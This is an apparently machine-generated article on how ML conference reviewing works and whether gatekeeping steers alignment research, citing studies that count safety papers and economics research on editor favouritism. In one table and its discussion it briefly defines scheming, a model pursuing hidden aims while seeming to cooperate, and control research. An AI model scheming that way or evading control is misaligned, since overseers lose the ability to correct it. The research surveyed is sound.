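# Gatekeeping at machine learning venues and the legitimacy of alignment research

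## Who decides what a machine learning conference accepts, and what does acceptance confer?

Gatekeeping in science is the process by which editors, reviewers, organisers and prize committees decide what a field publishes or honours. In machine learning, the volunteers who run a few large annual conferences make most of these decisions. They can grant or withhold legitimacy, which is the acceptance of a line of work as proper research and is visible in publication, citation, hiring, funding and prizes. The thousands of papers they judge each year include some on AI alignment, the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Whether these volunteers have steered alignment research toward some methods and away from others depends first on who they are and what their approval confers.

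Methods in alignment research differ a good deal. Alignment training adjusts a model's behaviour by further training, often on people's ratings of its answers. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In red-teaming, researchers attack a model to find the conditions under which it misbehaves. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, and much of it involves no experiments on models.

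Sociologists studied gatekeeping in science long before machine learning conferences grew large. Diana Crane's *The Gatekeepers of Science* (1967) compared the authors whom journals published with the editors who selected them, and found the two groups similar in university, doctoral training and professional age. Hiding the authors' names did not change this. Crane suggested two possible causes, that editors may prefer the methods and style in which they trained or that they may favour people they know. Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton's *Patterns of Evaluation in Science* (1971) reached a more reassuring result. In the files of the journal *Physical Review* for 1948 to 1956, the relative standing of author and referee made no visible difference to the verdict. Both studies looked at who wrote a paper, and neither tested whether gatekeepers prefer certain methods, though Crane's first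 explanation suggests they might.

### Why conferences outrank journals

In computer science a conference paper is usually the final publication, whereas in most sciences a conference talk comes before a journal article. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, explain that many computer science conferences review full papers and often have as much prestige as journals, or more. Conferences also decide quickly, and authors who met ICML's January 28, 2026 deadline had a decision on April 30. Their higher prestige shows in a scheme at this year's NeurIPS, which has given 88 papers from three well-regarded journals a place on its programme for "increased visibility" (NeurIPS, 2026).

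Four conferences come up repeatedly in what follows:

- NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, meets each December. Its main track (the ordinary route for research papers, as distinct from workshops and special tracks) accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).
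- ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, meets in the summer. By the opening-day count of ICML (2026), 20,456 people attended in person in Seoul this July.
- ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, reviews in the open: ICLR makes even rejected papers public, with their authors' names, once reviewing ends.
- AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, covers AI as a whole. AAAI reviews in two phases and rejects some papers after the first.

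### One paper's way through ICML 2026

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Kim and colleagues divide the 2026 total into 23,918 main-track papers and 743 position papers, which argue for a view about the field and go to separate reviewers. ICML's own fact sheet lists the whole total under the main track. The conference accepted 6,552 of the 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%. The program committee is everyone who judges the submissions.

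| Role | Number at ICML 2026 | How a person comes to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 17,886 | Program chairs recruit some, authors must nominate others, and area chairs call in a few late. The standard requirement is two earlier peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. |
| Area chair | 1,728 | Program chairs select them, partly from open nominations. They need the seniority of an assistant professor or the industry equivalent. |
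| Senior area chair | 251 | Program chairs invite them. |
| Program chair | 4 | The conference's leadership appoints them. |

The most detailed public account of how program chairs get their posts comes from NeurIPS (2026). The board appointed a senior program chair, Finale Doshi-Velez, who then built the rest of the program chair team in discussion with the board. The general chairs filled the other organising posts from hundreds of applications and from the recommendations of "trusted members of our community". They first found a senior person for each team, typically someone who had done a similar job before.

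ICML's board also draws heavily on people who have run the conference. In 2018 John Langford, then its president-elect, listed the 21 members and why each was on the board, and 13 had been, or were about to be, a general or program chair. Many seats are elected. According to a help page for the voting software, on the site of the computer vision conference ECCV, everyone active in ICML in the previous six years can vote. Some organisers also return from year to year. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, lists five program chairs for next year, two of whom held organising posts in 2026. Any large volunteer body would probably look much like this, since experience is scarce and the work is heavy. But this means that people already well established in the field choose most of those who will judge its work next.

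Papers are submitted without their authors' names, and area chairs cannot see the names either. ICML 2026 requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and anyone with four or more papers must serve on the committee in some role, with some exceptions (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). ICLR has gone further for 2027, when each author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had none. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a committee member among the authors. This is weak evidence of unfairness, because ICLR found that many of these papers were poor or machine-written. But the chairs concede that the new limit will also affect some established interdisciplinary researchers who have published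 elsewhere, and an alignment researcher who came from philosophy or mathematics could easily be one of them.

The next step is assigning reviewers, which begins with reviewers reading abstracts and bidding on the papers they would like to review. Software then proposes matches based on the bids and on scores of how well each person's expertise fits each paper. The area chair, the committee member who oversees a paper's reviewers and recommends a decision, checks that the paper has four qualified reviewers. At ICML, area chairs can replace two of the four on their own authority before any reviews are written, but they need a senior area chair's approval to replace a third.

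Reviewers had four weeks to review five or six papers each. On ICML's form, they rated soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then gave an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a score for their own confidence. The overall recommendation depends partly on predicting a paper's influence. A weak accept (4) requires a contribution "that others are likely to build on", while an accept (5) requires high impact on at least one sub-area of AI or a fair impact on several. ICLR's chairs call correctness mostly objective but significance "entirely subjective", and add that research communities "are defined by their collective taste in problems and solutions". When judging significance, a reviewer could therefore favour one method over another without breaking a rule.

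The authors then reply. ICML allowed a rebuttal from the authors, an answer from the reviewer and a final reply from the authors, each of at most 5,000 characters. Every reviewer had to write a final justification that took the rebuttal into account, but did not have to change their score.

After discussion with the reviewers, the area chair writes a meta-review, a short text that weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. There were 24,661 papers and 1,728 area chairs, so each chair handled about 14. ICML tells area chairs to go by the content of the reviews, not just average scores, and lets them recommend against the reviewers' consensus if their reasoning is "extra solid". At NeurIPS, the *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* make area chairs responsible for initial acceptance decisions, and *Refining the Review Cycle*, an announcement for 2026, acknowledges that their judgement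 "largely determines our program". Under the 2026 pilot, before authors reply to the reviews, area chairs tell them which concerns are critical and which they may ignore.

Each senior area chair at ICML supervises about seven area chairs, and through them about 95 main-track papers. The senior area chairs make the first round of decisions with their area chairs, then meet with the program chairs to go through borderline papers and those where an area chair has gone against the reviewers. ICML set aside April 20 to 24 for this second step. The program chairs have the final word on every main-track paper, but four people cannot read 24,000 papers in a week. At NeurIPS in 2025, the chairs checked by hand many of the papers whose decisions did not match their scores, but NeurIPS admits they lacked the time to check them all.

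One area chair and three or four reviewers mostly decide whether a single paper is accepted. Program chairs have more influence over what kinds of paper do well because, as *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal et al., 2024) describes, at AI conferences they write the review form, set the criteria and decide whom to recruit. NeurIPS is now moving some of that influence to area chairs. In 2026 it planned forums in which area chairs would define the core standards for their own "subcommunities", and it aimed to give each area chair papers from a single subject area. Alignment papers could benefit if their field has its own area chairs, who can judge the work on its own terms, but they could lose out if they fall between areas and are held to whatever standards their area chair has agreed with colleagues.

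### What acceptance brings

Authors can reach readers without a conference. ICML allows them to post a paper publicly before or during review, and many do. Acceptance adds a mark of approval that other institutions rely on. The chairs of ICLR say that institutions award jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power, among other things, partly on the basis of published papers. They reason that the impact of research often takes years to show, so those who must decide sooner use publication as a stand-in. Kuznetsov and colleagues add that some doctoral programmes require a set number of peer-reviewed papers. United States immigration officials also count scholarly articles, and service as a judge of others' research, as evidence for the O-1A visa for people of extraordinary ability.

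Acceptance may matter even more outside the field. Legislators and journalists usually cannot assess a technical claim about AI, and peer review gives them evidence that somebody competent has looked at it. ICLR's chairs name this as one of the purposes of reviewing. According to the October newsletter of NeurIPS (2026), authors whose papers are accepted there now write a summary of up to 150 words for readers such as journalists and policymakers. Credibility with these readers is a large part of what acceptance offers research on whether AI systems are safe, because the findings bear directly on regulation.

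Citations are harder to credit to the conference. Accepted papers get a place in the proceedings and, if their authors attend, an audience, both of which should increase citations. But reviewers also try to pick papers that others will build on, so good selection could explain a higher citation count among accepted papers as easily as acceptance itself could.

Acceptance also brings a say in later decisions. ICML normally requires reviewers to have two earlier papers in related venues, so the people whose papers a conference accepts this year are the ones it can recruit as reviewers in later years. If researchers who use a particular method seldom get papers accepted, few of them will be on the committee.

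### Noise and tilt

Reviewers make mistakes, but mistakes alone do not steer a field. It matters whether verdicts vary without favouring any kind of paper (noise) or systematically favour one kind over another of equal merit (tilt).

At NeurIPS 2021, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and reviewers could flag any paper that raised an ethical problem. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 23 papers on the original copy and 22 on the duplicate, with only three papers flagged on both. The organisers attributed the mismatch to uncertainty about what deserved a flag. The figures show how much an outcome can depend on who reads the paper, but they don't measure how often committees disagree about acceptance, because ethics flags are much rarer than rejections.

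An example with invented numbers shows why noise and bias have different effects. Suppose that researchers submit 1,000 papers using method A and 1,000 equally good papers using method B, and that the conference accepts about 27% overall. If its decisions are noisy but favor neither method, around 270 of each get in. Many authors have reason to feel aggrieved, but neither method gains on the other. If the conference instead favors method A, accepting 30% of the A papers and 23% of the B papers, method A gets 300 publications and method B gets 230. Jobs, grants and future committee seats then follow in roughly that proportion.

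Resubmission reduces the tilt but doesn't remove it. If every author tries up to three times and the odds stay the same on each attempt, the chance of getting in at least once is 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the chance on a single try. This is about 66% for an A paper and 54% for a B paper. B's authors also wait longer on average, which hurts most when a student needs a paper to graduate. Noise causes delays too, but they fall equally on every method unless the people least able to withstand repeated rejection are concentrated in one kind of research, in which case noise could shift the field indirectly.

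A few reviewers can be enough to skew what a conference accepts. In 2008 Langford described "torpedo reviewing," in a passage that Russo (2021) quotes at length in *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences*. If two or three reviewers out of hundreds object to a research direction, they can bid for every paper on it, give each one terrible reviews and keep the whole line of work from being published. Langford considered this a real danger, since some reviewers already bid for papers they expect to reject because they assume a rejection takes less work. Neither he nor Russo measured how often torpedo reviewing happens. ICML's current rules offer some protection by letting an area chair replace two reviewers or overrule a hostile panel, but this doesn't help if the area chair shares the objection.

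A conference programme alone cannot show whether reviewers are biased against a topic. It might include few papers on agent foundations because reviewers scored them unfairly low, because the papers were weaker, or because researchers submitted few. Separating these explanations would require data on submissions and review scores for each topic, and a measure of merit independent of the reviewers.

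## Which alignment research do the main conferences publish?

Main conference tracks now contain a good deal of AI safety research, and nearly three quarters of it is interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. These findings come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which sorted 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI supplied 76.5% of the papers, three conferences on natural language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) supplied 21.1%, and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) supplied 2.5%.

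Silva works with the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Oduro with the research institute Data & Society. They wanted to know whether safety research covers harm to Black communities, so they first had to work out what safety research consists of.

### How Silva and Oduro sorted the papers

The count depends on what qualifies as safety, and Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition. They count a paper as safety research if it aims to understand very capable AI systems, to align them, or to protect against misuse, escape from human control and catastrophic risks such as help with building weapons of mass destruction. They classify research on the harms AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, as AI ethics. Papers on the robustness or explanation of narrower models count as reliability research, and everything else is general machine learning.

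Written rules settle the borderline cases. Papers on how neural networks represent information count as safety, even if they study a toy network, while papers on explaining automated decisions to the people affected count as ethics. Attacks that extract private data from a large language model count as safety, but privacy-preserving training methods count as ethics. Papers on social bias in language models count as ethics unless the authors treat it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. This last rule greatly affects what the study can show about race.

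A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, first sorted the papers into the four classes by title and abstract. It was instructed to label unclear cases as safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove papers but not recover them. This left 8,374 candidates, 3,172 of them safety papers. A second version of the model then reread the candidates with a much longer prompt and scored how central the concern was, from 1 (a side note) to 3 (the main goal). Papers that scored 1 were excluded, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The model also gave each of these papers one primary subject and listed its methods and kinds of evidence, with several of each allowed.

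Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running the same prompts through Gemma 4, a model from a different family, on samples of 400 and 454 papers. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper at the first stage. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.89. The models agreed 85% of the time on whether a candidate was central enough to stay, but kappa was only 0.46 because most candidates pass that test, so the models would have agreed on a little over 70% of them by chance. Kappa for the broad subject group, such as interpretability or technical governance, was 0.83.

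One of the authors then reviewed the 131 labels on which the models differed and agreed with the study's own model on 96. At the first stage, though, the author agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases, each time because the study's model had wrongly kept a paper. The second stage is meant to catch such papers, but some probably got through, and nobody checked for mistakes that both models made. The large proportions look dependable, but counts below ten could easily change with another model or prompt.

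### What the safety papers are about

Conferences do publish safety research, and its share of accepted papers has grown. They accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the growth came after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so safety narrowly overtook ethics in 2025. The gap was wider at the seven machine learning and language conferences, which accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

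Those seven conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers, partly for historical reasons. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) observed in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that safety had no conference of its own and relied on workshops and panels at meetings such as NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Fairness researchers had by then turned an ICML workshop into FAccT, which gave ethics researchers another place to publish. A safety researcher who wanted a full conference paper still had to satisfy the reviewers of a general conference.

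The safety papers divide by primary subject as follows:

| Primary subject | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
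| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Seven other subjects | 81 | 3.7% |

Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 28 papers, 1.3% of the total. Control research looks for ways to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. Scheming is the pursuit of hidden aims by a model that appears to cooperate, and dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks the field cites when making its case to the public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

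That is too strong, because each paper has only one primary subject. A paper that attacks a model to see whether it will help with a bioweapon could well be counted under red-teaming. The 28 also exclude scalable oversight, 18 papers on monitoring and three on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. Silva and Oduro also left out the conferences' datasets-and-benchmarks tracks. This probably removed more evaluations of dangerous capabilities than papers on most other subjects, since evaluations are often benchmarks, shared tests for comparing models. Even if relabelling tripled the 28, they would still be under 4% of safety papers.

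As the field grew, the share of safety papers on interpretability and monitoring fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The share on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60% as researchers turned to the language models behind chatbots.

The main conferences accepted roughly as many agent foundations papers at the end of the period as at the beginning, about eight compared with six. The total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so agent foundations fell from 17.6% of them to 0.6%, and Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared". The conferences also almost tripled in size, so its share of all accepted papers fell from about nine in every 10,000 to four. With numbers this small, a few more or fewer acceptances would change the trend.

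The safety papers resemble one another more in method than in subject. Automated metrics (scores computed by a program) appear in 93.8% of them, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. About 38% analyse a model's internals and 21% design attacks. Only 1.1% include a study of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and even fewer use evidence from deployed systems (0.8%) or audits (0.4%). An interpretability paper that reports one accuracy figure would count towards the 93.8%, so that figure doesn't measure how many researchers are trying to set benchmark records.

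For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on safety or ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why studies of people are so uncommon. The obstacles that affected respondents most were time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less than the others did, and many respondents described tension with mentors or institutions over such work. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a multidisciplinary conference on safe and ethical AI, so safety researchers at large are probably less enthusiastic about studies of people.

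Silva and Oduro worked from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a small user study mentioned only in the body of a paper. They also left out workshops, where much safety research appears, and papers in Findings, a secondary series for natural language processing. Their data also excludes rejected papers, so the figures don't show whether reviewers rejected the missing work or nobody submitted it.

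### Safety under a broader definition

A broader definition makes safety research look much larger and rather less concerned with alignment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, define safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Many of the matches were unrelated, so they used a language model to check whether each paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics. Two human annotators agreed with the model on 91% and 94% of a sample of 120 decisions.

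This left 6,442 papers. By keyword, 2,874 were purely safety, 2,959 were purely ethics and 609 were a mixture. By this count the two fields are about the same size over the period, even though it leaves out two of the largest conferences in the year when safety grew most. By contrast, Silva and Oduro found almost two ethics papers for every safety paper over the six years, with more safety papers than ethics papers only in 2025.

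The two sets of conferences overlap, and Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers. They put 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers in their own ethics class, but only 27.3% of the safety papers in their safety class. Another 31.0% went to reliability and 32.1% to general machine learning, including papers on "conservative" reinforcement learning that use safety terms in a different sense. Statements about how much safety research a conference publishes therefore mean little without a definition. Under the broader definition, the less common kinds of alignment research are a smaller share of a larger total.

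Philosophers and safety researchers have been arguing for some time over how to define AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the name "Catastrophic Conception" for definitions that make safety wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and contrasts them with a broader conception that includes accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh systematically reviewed mostly peer-reviewed work and found that safety research covers a wide range of risks over the whole life of an AI system. They use this finding to dispute the idea that safety is chiefly about human extinction, and they hope a broader view will bring more people into the discussion. But their review mostly covers research that reviewers accepted. If reviewers dislike speculative work on catastrophe, the review will make the field look broader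 and more practical than its members' interests are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that later reviews include more preprints, technical reports and forum posts.

Another reason to keep the definition narrow, unrelated to extinction, is that researchers and companies can present ordinary product improvement as safety progress if any gain in reliability counts as safety. Silva and Oduro gave reliability its own class partly to avoid this, but mainly because AI companies use the narrow definition when they decide which risks require action. They adopted that definition in order to criticise it.

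### How separate safety and ethics are

Roytburg and Miller also mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set, and found that 83.1% were between authors on the same side. The labels behind this figure are crude, because an author whose papers match even one keyword from each list counts as mixed. By that standard, 51% of the authors were mixed.

One study argues that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authorship between them. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific authors link many people throughout the network, and it has little to do with safety and ethics.

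Co-authorship distances also suggest a mild separation between safety and ethics researchers. About 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The share is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so safety researchers are the more closely connected group. An ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

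The gap is much wider in what the papers discuss. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to safety, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection and from work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. On both scales, 95.4% of papers scored low.

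A low score does not imply hostility, since a paper about a training algorithm that never mentions fairness would get one. Open rejection of the other side was rare, at 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. The scores are also less reliable than they appear, because kappa between the model and the human annotators was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after the annotators read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

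Work that explains a model through its internal mechanisms appeared almost entirely in the safety papers, while research that involves affected people in the design of a system appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers. The two groups came closest on value alignment, where critics from ethics ask whether disputed values can ever form a single training target.

Neither study looked at reviewers, but separate groups of authors probably lead to separate groups of reviewers, because conferences recruit reviewers from their past authors. If the software that matches papers to reviewers works well, each group will mostly review papers from its own side. A paper that draws on both sides is more likely to get a reviewer who knows only one of the two literatures.

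### Two complaints about the same programmes

Silva and Oduro take their argument from Sylvia Wynter, a theorist who holds that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were all of humanity. They argue that AI safety has inherited this habit, because the field promises to protect everyone but its members define safety so that some people's suffering counts as catastrophe and other people's only as bias. Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most set none for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA and Cohere cover it in some form.

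Silva and Oduro derived three predictions from this argument and said what would count against each. They predicted that research on racial harm would not appear at the venues that publish safety research, that safety researchers would measure models and seldom study people, and that authors would describe racial harm as bias even when a safety technique had caused it.

All three results were as expected. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Across safety and ethics, 254 papers treated race as a substantial topic. Of these, 139 appeared at the three small ethics conferences and 30 at the four large machine learning ones. Only three of the 254 described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training itself, harmed speakers of African American English,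 and they presented this as an ethics problem.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of the result follows from the sorting rules. The rules normally put a paper on racial bias in a language model in the ethics class, so the safety class loses many of the papers that would mention race before the counting starts. They offer three measures meant to avoid this problem, but one of them, the number of safety papers that mention race, depends on which papers are in the safety class. The other two, where race-focused papers appear and which vocabulary their authors use, are less affected.

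However, safety research has not crowded out research on race. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, faster than accepted papers as a whole. The evidence supports the narrower claim that work on racial harm mostly appears at other conferences and under another name.

Silva and Oduro's explanation, that a preoccupation with catastrophe pushed racial harm out of safety research, is hard to reconcile with their own count. It implies that the conferences would publish many papers on catastrophe, and Silva and Oduro were surprised to find only 28. Safety researchers' habit of measuring models seems a better explanation. Of the 77 papers that name Black communities, 21% draw on participants, 19% on deployed systems and 14% on audits, and safety researchers hardly use any of these sources.

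Alignment theorists find too little conceptual, abstract and long-term work in the same programmes. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, an update on the proceedings of a small alignment conference, wrote that safety work at machine learning conferences and in industry is "heavily slanted toward near-term concerns" and toward ideas that researchers can test by experiment. They think the neglected work has no good venue. They accept that the slant is partly justified, because today's more capable models guide theory and make experiments far more informative.

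Riedel has since started a journal with Dan MacKinlay. Their *An Alignment Journal* (2026) suggests that the exclusion might occur because conferences lack suitable reviewers for some foundational research, and because a paper that improves no score on a recognised benchmark does not fit the form they accept. The Alignment Journal's later plans add that conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated, and that conferences often fail to support research outside conventional computer science. These sources are not independent, since Riedel is behind both the proceedings and the journal, and people launching a venue have a reason to find fault with existing ones. The sources report experience and give no acceptance rates.

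The count gives them some support. Ten conferences accepted a total of 37 papers on agent foundations in six years, or about six a year. But the count doesn't cover all alignment theory. A theorem about how a weak supervisor can check a stronger system would probably be counted under scalable oversight, and one about what interpretability methods can recover under interpretability. Silva and Oduro recorded which papers used formal theory, but their table of methods omits that figure.

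Theorists and researchers who study people both object to the dominance of automated scores, but they want different alternatives. A conference could accept many more theorems without publishing more studies of people, and adding reviewers for audits and interviews would not help agent foundations research. The theorists' own journal, the Alignment Journal, rejects benchmark papers without review and for now is also unlikely to consider work on the societal impacts, ethics or governance of AI.

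## Do journal editors steer fields toward their own interests?

No one can observe what a conference would have accepted with other people in charge, but journals come closer to allowing that comparison because an editor serves for some years and then hands over to someone else. Economists have studied these handovers most closely, a few using journals' own submission files. They find that editors and reviewers treat people they know somewhat better than strangers, but the evidence that editors pull a journal toward their own research topics is much weaker.

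Suppose that a journal publishes more papers by an editor's friends, or on the editor's subject, once the editor takes over. The editor may be accepting papers that would fail if they came from strangers or dealt with another subject (favouritism). An editor who knows the people or the subject well may also recognise good papers that others would miss (better information). Or authors may send the journal more papers, or better ones, because they expect a sympathetic reading (authors' choice of where to submit). Each explanation predicts something different:

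| Explanation | Submissions | Decisions on papers of equal quality | Later citations of the accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Need not change | More lenient | Lower |
| Better information | Need not change | More accurate, so kinder to strong papers and harsher on weak ones | Higher |
| Authors' choice | More papers, or better ones | Unchanged | Higher if authors send better papers, otherwise unchanged |

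Most of these studies measure quality by citations, which would make successful steering look like good judgement. If an editor turned a field toward a topic, other researchers would take it up and cite the papers that the editor had published.

### How a change of editor works as a natural experiment

The best-known study, *Networks and Productivity* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons, 2012), uses over 50,000 articles published since 1955 in 30 economics and finance journals to test whether a university publishes more in a journal while one of its professors edits it. Drew Fudenberg of Harvard, for example, became an editor of *Econometrica* in 1996. Because papers take time to reach print, Brogaard and colleagues allowed two years and counted Harvard's *Econometrica* papers from 1998 as connected to an editor. They could then compare Harvard's output in the journal with its output in years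 when it had no editor there.

The comparison needs several controls, which a regression supplies:

Papers = ρ × Editor + journal-year effect + university-journal effect + university-year effect + error

"Papers" is the number of articles that one university publishes in one journal in one year, and "Editor" is 1 if the university had an editor at that journal at the relevant time and 0 if not. The journal-year effect allows for journals that print more in some years. The university-journal effect allows for a university that is always strong in a journal's subject, and the university-year effect allows for one that is publishing more overall. ρ is the number of extra papers associated with having an editor, after accounting for these effects.

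These controls don't account for how journals choose editors. A journal that wants more game theory might appoint a game theorist, and it would then publish more papers by that editor's colleagues because of their field, whoever made the decisions. IZA's *Social ties increase the chance of getting published in economics journals*, which summarizes a similar study by the economist Colussi, raises the same possibility. Brogaard and colleagues tested for it by treating each editor as if they had started a year or two early. If the journal had changed direction before the appointment, publications by the editor's colleagues should have risen in those years too, but they rose only slightly. The large increase came during the editor's term and disappeared almost as soon as the term ended.

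On average, a university published about 100% more papers in a journal while one of its faculty was the editor. The department's output in other journals stayed flat, which suggests that hosting the journal had not made it more productive overall. Papers by the editor's colleagues also drew 10–20% more citations than other papers in the same journal and year, after similar controls. Brogaard et al. concluded that editors were using inside knowledge to find good papers.

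### Who wrote the extra papers?

A department's total includes the editor's own papers. Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network Effects or Rent Extraction?*, separated these from colleagues' papers, using the boards of 106 economics journals from 1990 to 2011. When someone joined a board, that person's department published 0.159 more articles a year in the journal. Board members wrote or co-wrote 73% of the additional articles. In 28 of the 30 journals that Brogaard and colleagues had used, board members accounted for essentially all of the increase.

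In the larger set of journals, colleagues published about 11% more articles without a board member as co-author, but only from around the seventh year of a term, which is late for the appointment to be the cause.

Ductor and Visser also dispute the citation result. They argue that the version published in 2014 compares an editor's colleagues with unconnected authors, who may differ in many other ways. The 2012 draft describes controls for each university's usual standing in each journal, which would answer part of this objection. Ductor and Visser instead compared each department's papers in years with and without a board member. Papers that board members wrote alone received about 23% fewer citations if they appeared during the author's time on the board. Citations to the department's other papers did not change significantly, so there was no sign that editors were finding neglected work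 by their colleagues or holding their colleagues' work to a lower standard.

This looks like a privilege that board members enjoy themselves. They probably weren't just having productive years, because *Women in Editorial Boards* (Funk, Iriberri and Venus, 2026) found that economists publish about 0.7 fewer papers in total over the first five years after taking an editorial post. Board members may still submit more of their work to a journal they know well, and we can't tell from published articles whether they do. The pattern also isn't universal. *I Publish in I Edit?* followed 65 researchers who joined the boards of five urology journals in 2006 and found no significant change in the share of their papers that appeared in their own journal.

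Board members' co-authors also benefit, though not by much. In an earlier paper, *When a coauthor joins an editorial board*, Ductor and Visser (2021) followed 21,303 economists, excluding papers written with the board member. The economists published 6.6% more articles in a journal while a past co-author was on its board. The increase was 11% if the co-author had the final say on papers and 4.3% if they mainly wrote reviews.

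Two of the explanations have some support. The same economists also published more in journals where the co-author had no position, and the gain was larger for the less experienced. Ductor and Visser suggest that other editors treat a link to a newly prominent person as a sign of quality. But articles published in the co-author's journal during the term received fewer citations than the same author's articles there in other years, and of the explanations Ductor and Visser considered, only favouritism predicts that.

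People with connections may also be better researchers. *Do editors favor their students' work?* examined the early careers of nearly 2,000 economics graduates. Students of editors at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published more in both that journal and the *American Economic Review*, and did better on general measures of productivity.

### What submission files add

None of these studies had data on rejected papers, so none could separate an editor's decisions from authors' choices about where to submit. *Clubs and Networks in Economic Reviewing* (Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, 2023) can separate the two because it uses data on nearly 8,000 submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a respected economics journal, from 2007 to 2018. The journal accepted 6.2% of submissions. Its editors desk-rejected just over two thirds, meaning they turned them down without sending them to reviewers.

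Carrell and colleagues compared how the same editor treated different authors, controlling for the authors' records and the standing of their universities. Former colleagues of the editor were 4.6 percentage points more likely to avoid desk rejection, and authors from the same doctoral programme were 5.2 points more likely. The editor's co-authors were 26.5 points more likely to avoid it than authors at least four co-authorship steps away, though they made up less than 1% of the data. Authors in the same programme as the editor at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large American research organisation, were 12.2 points more likely. The NBER arranges its programmes by subject, so some of this advantage may come from shared interests rather than acquaintance.

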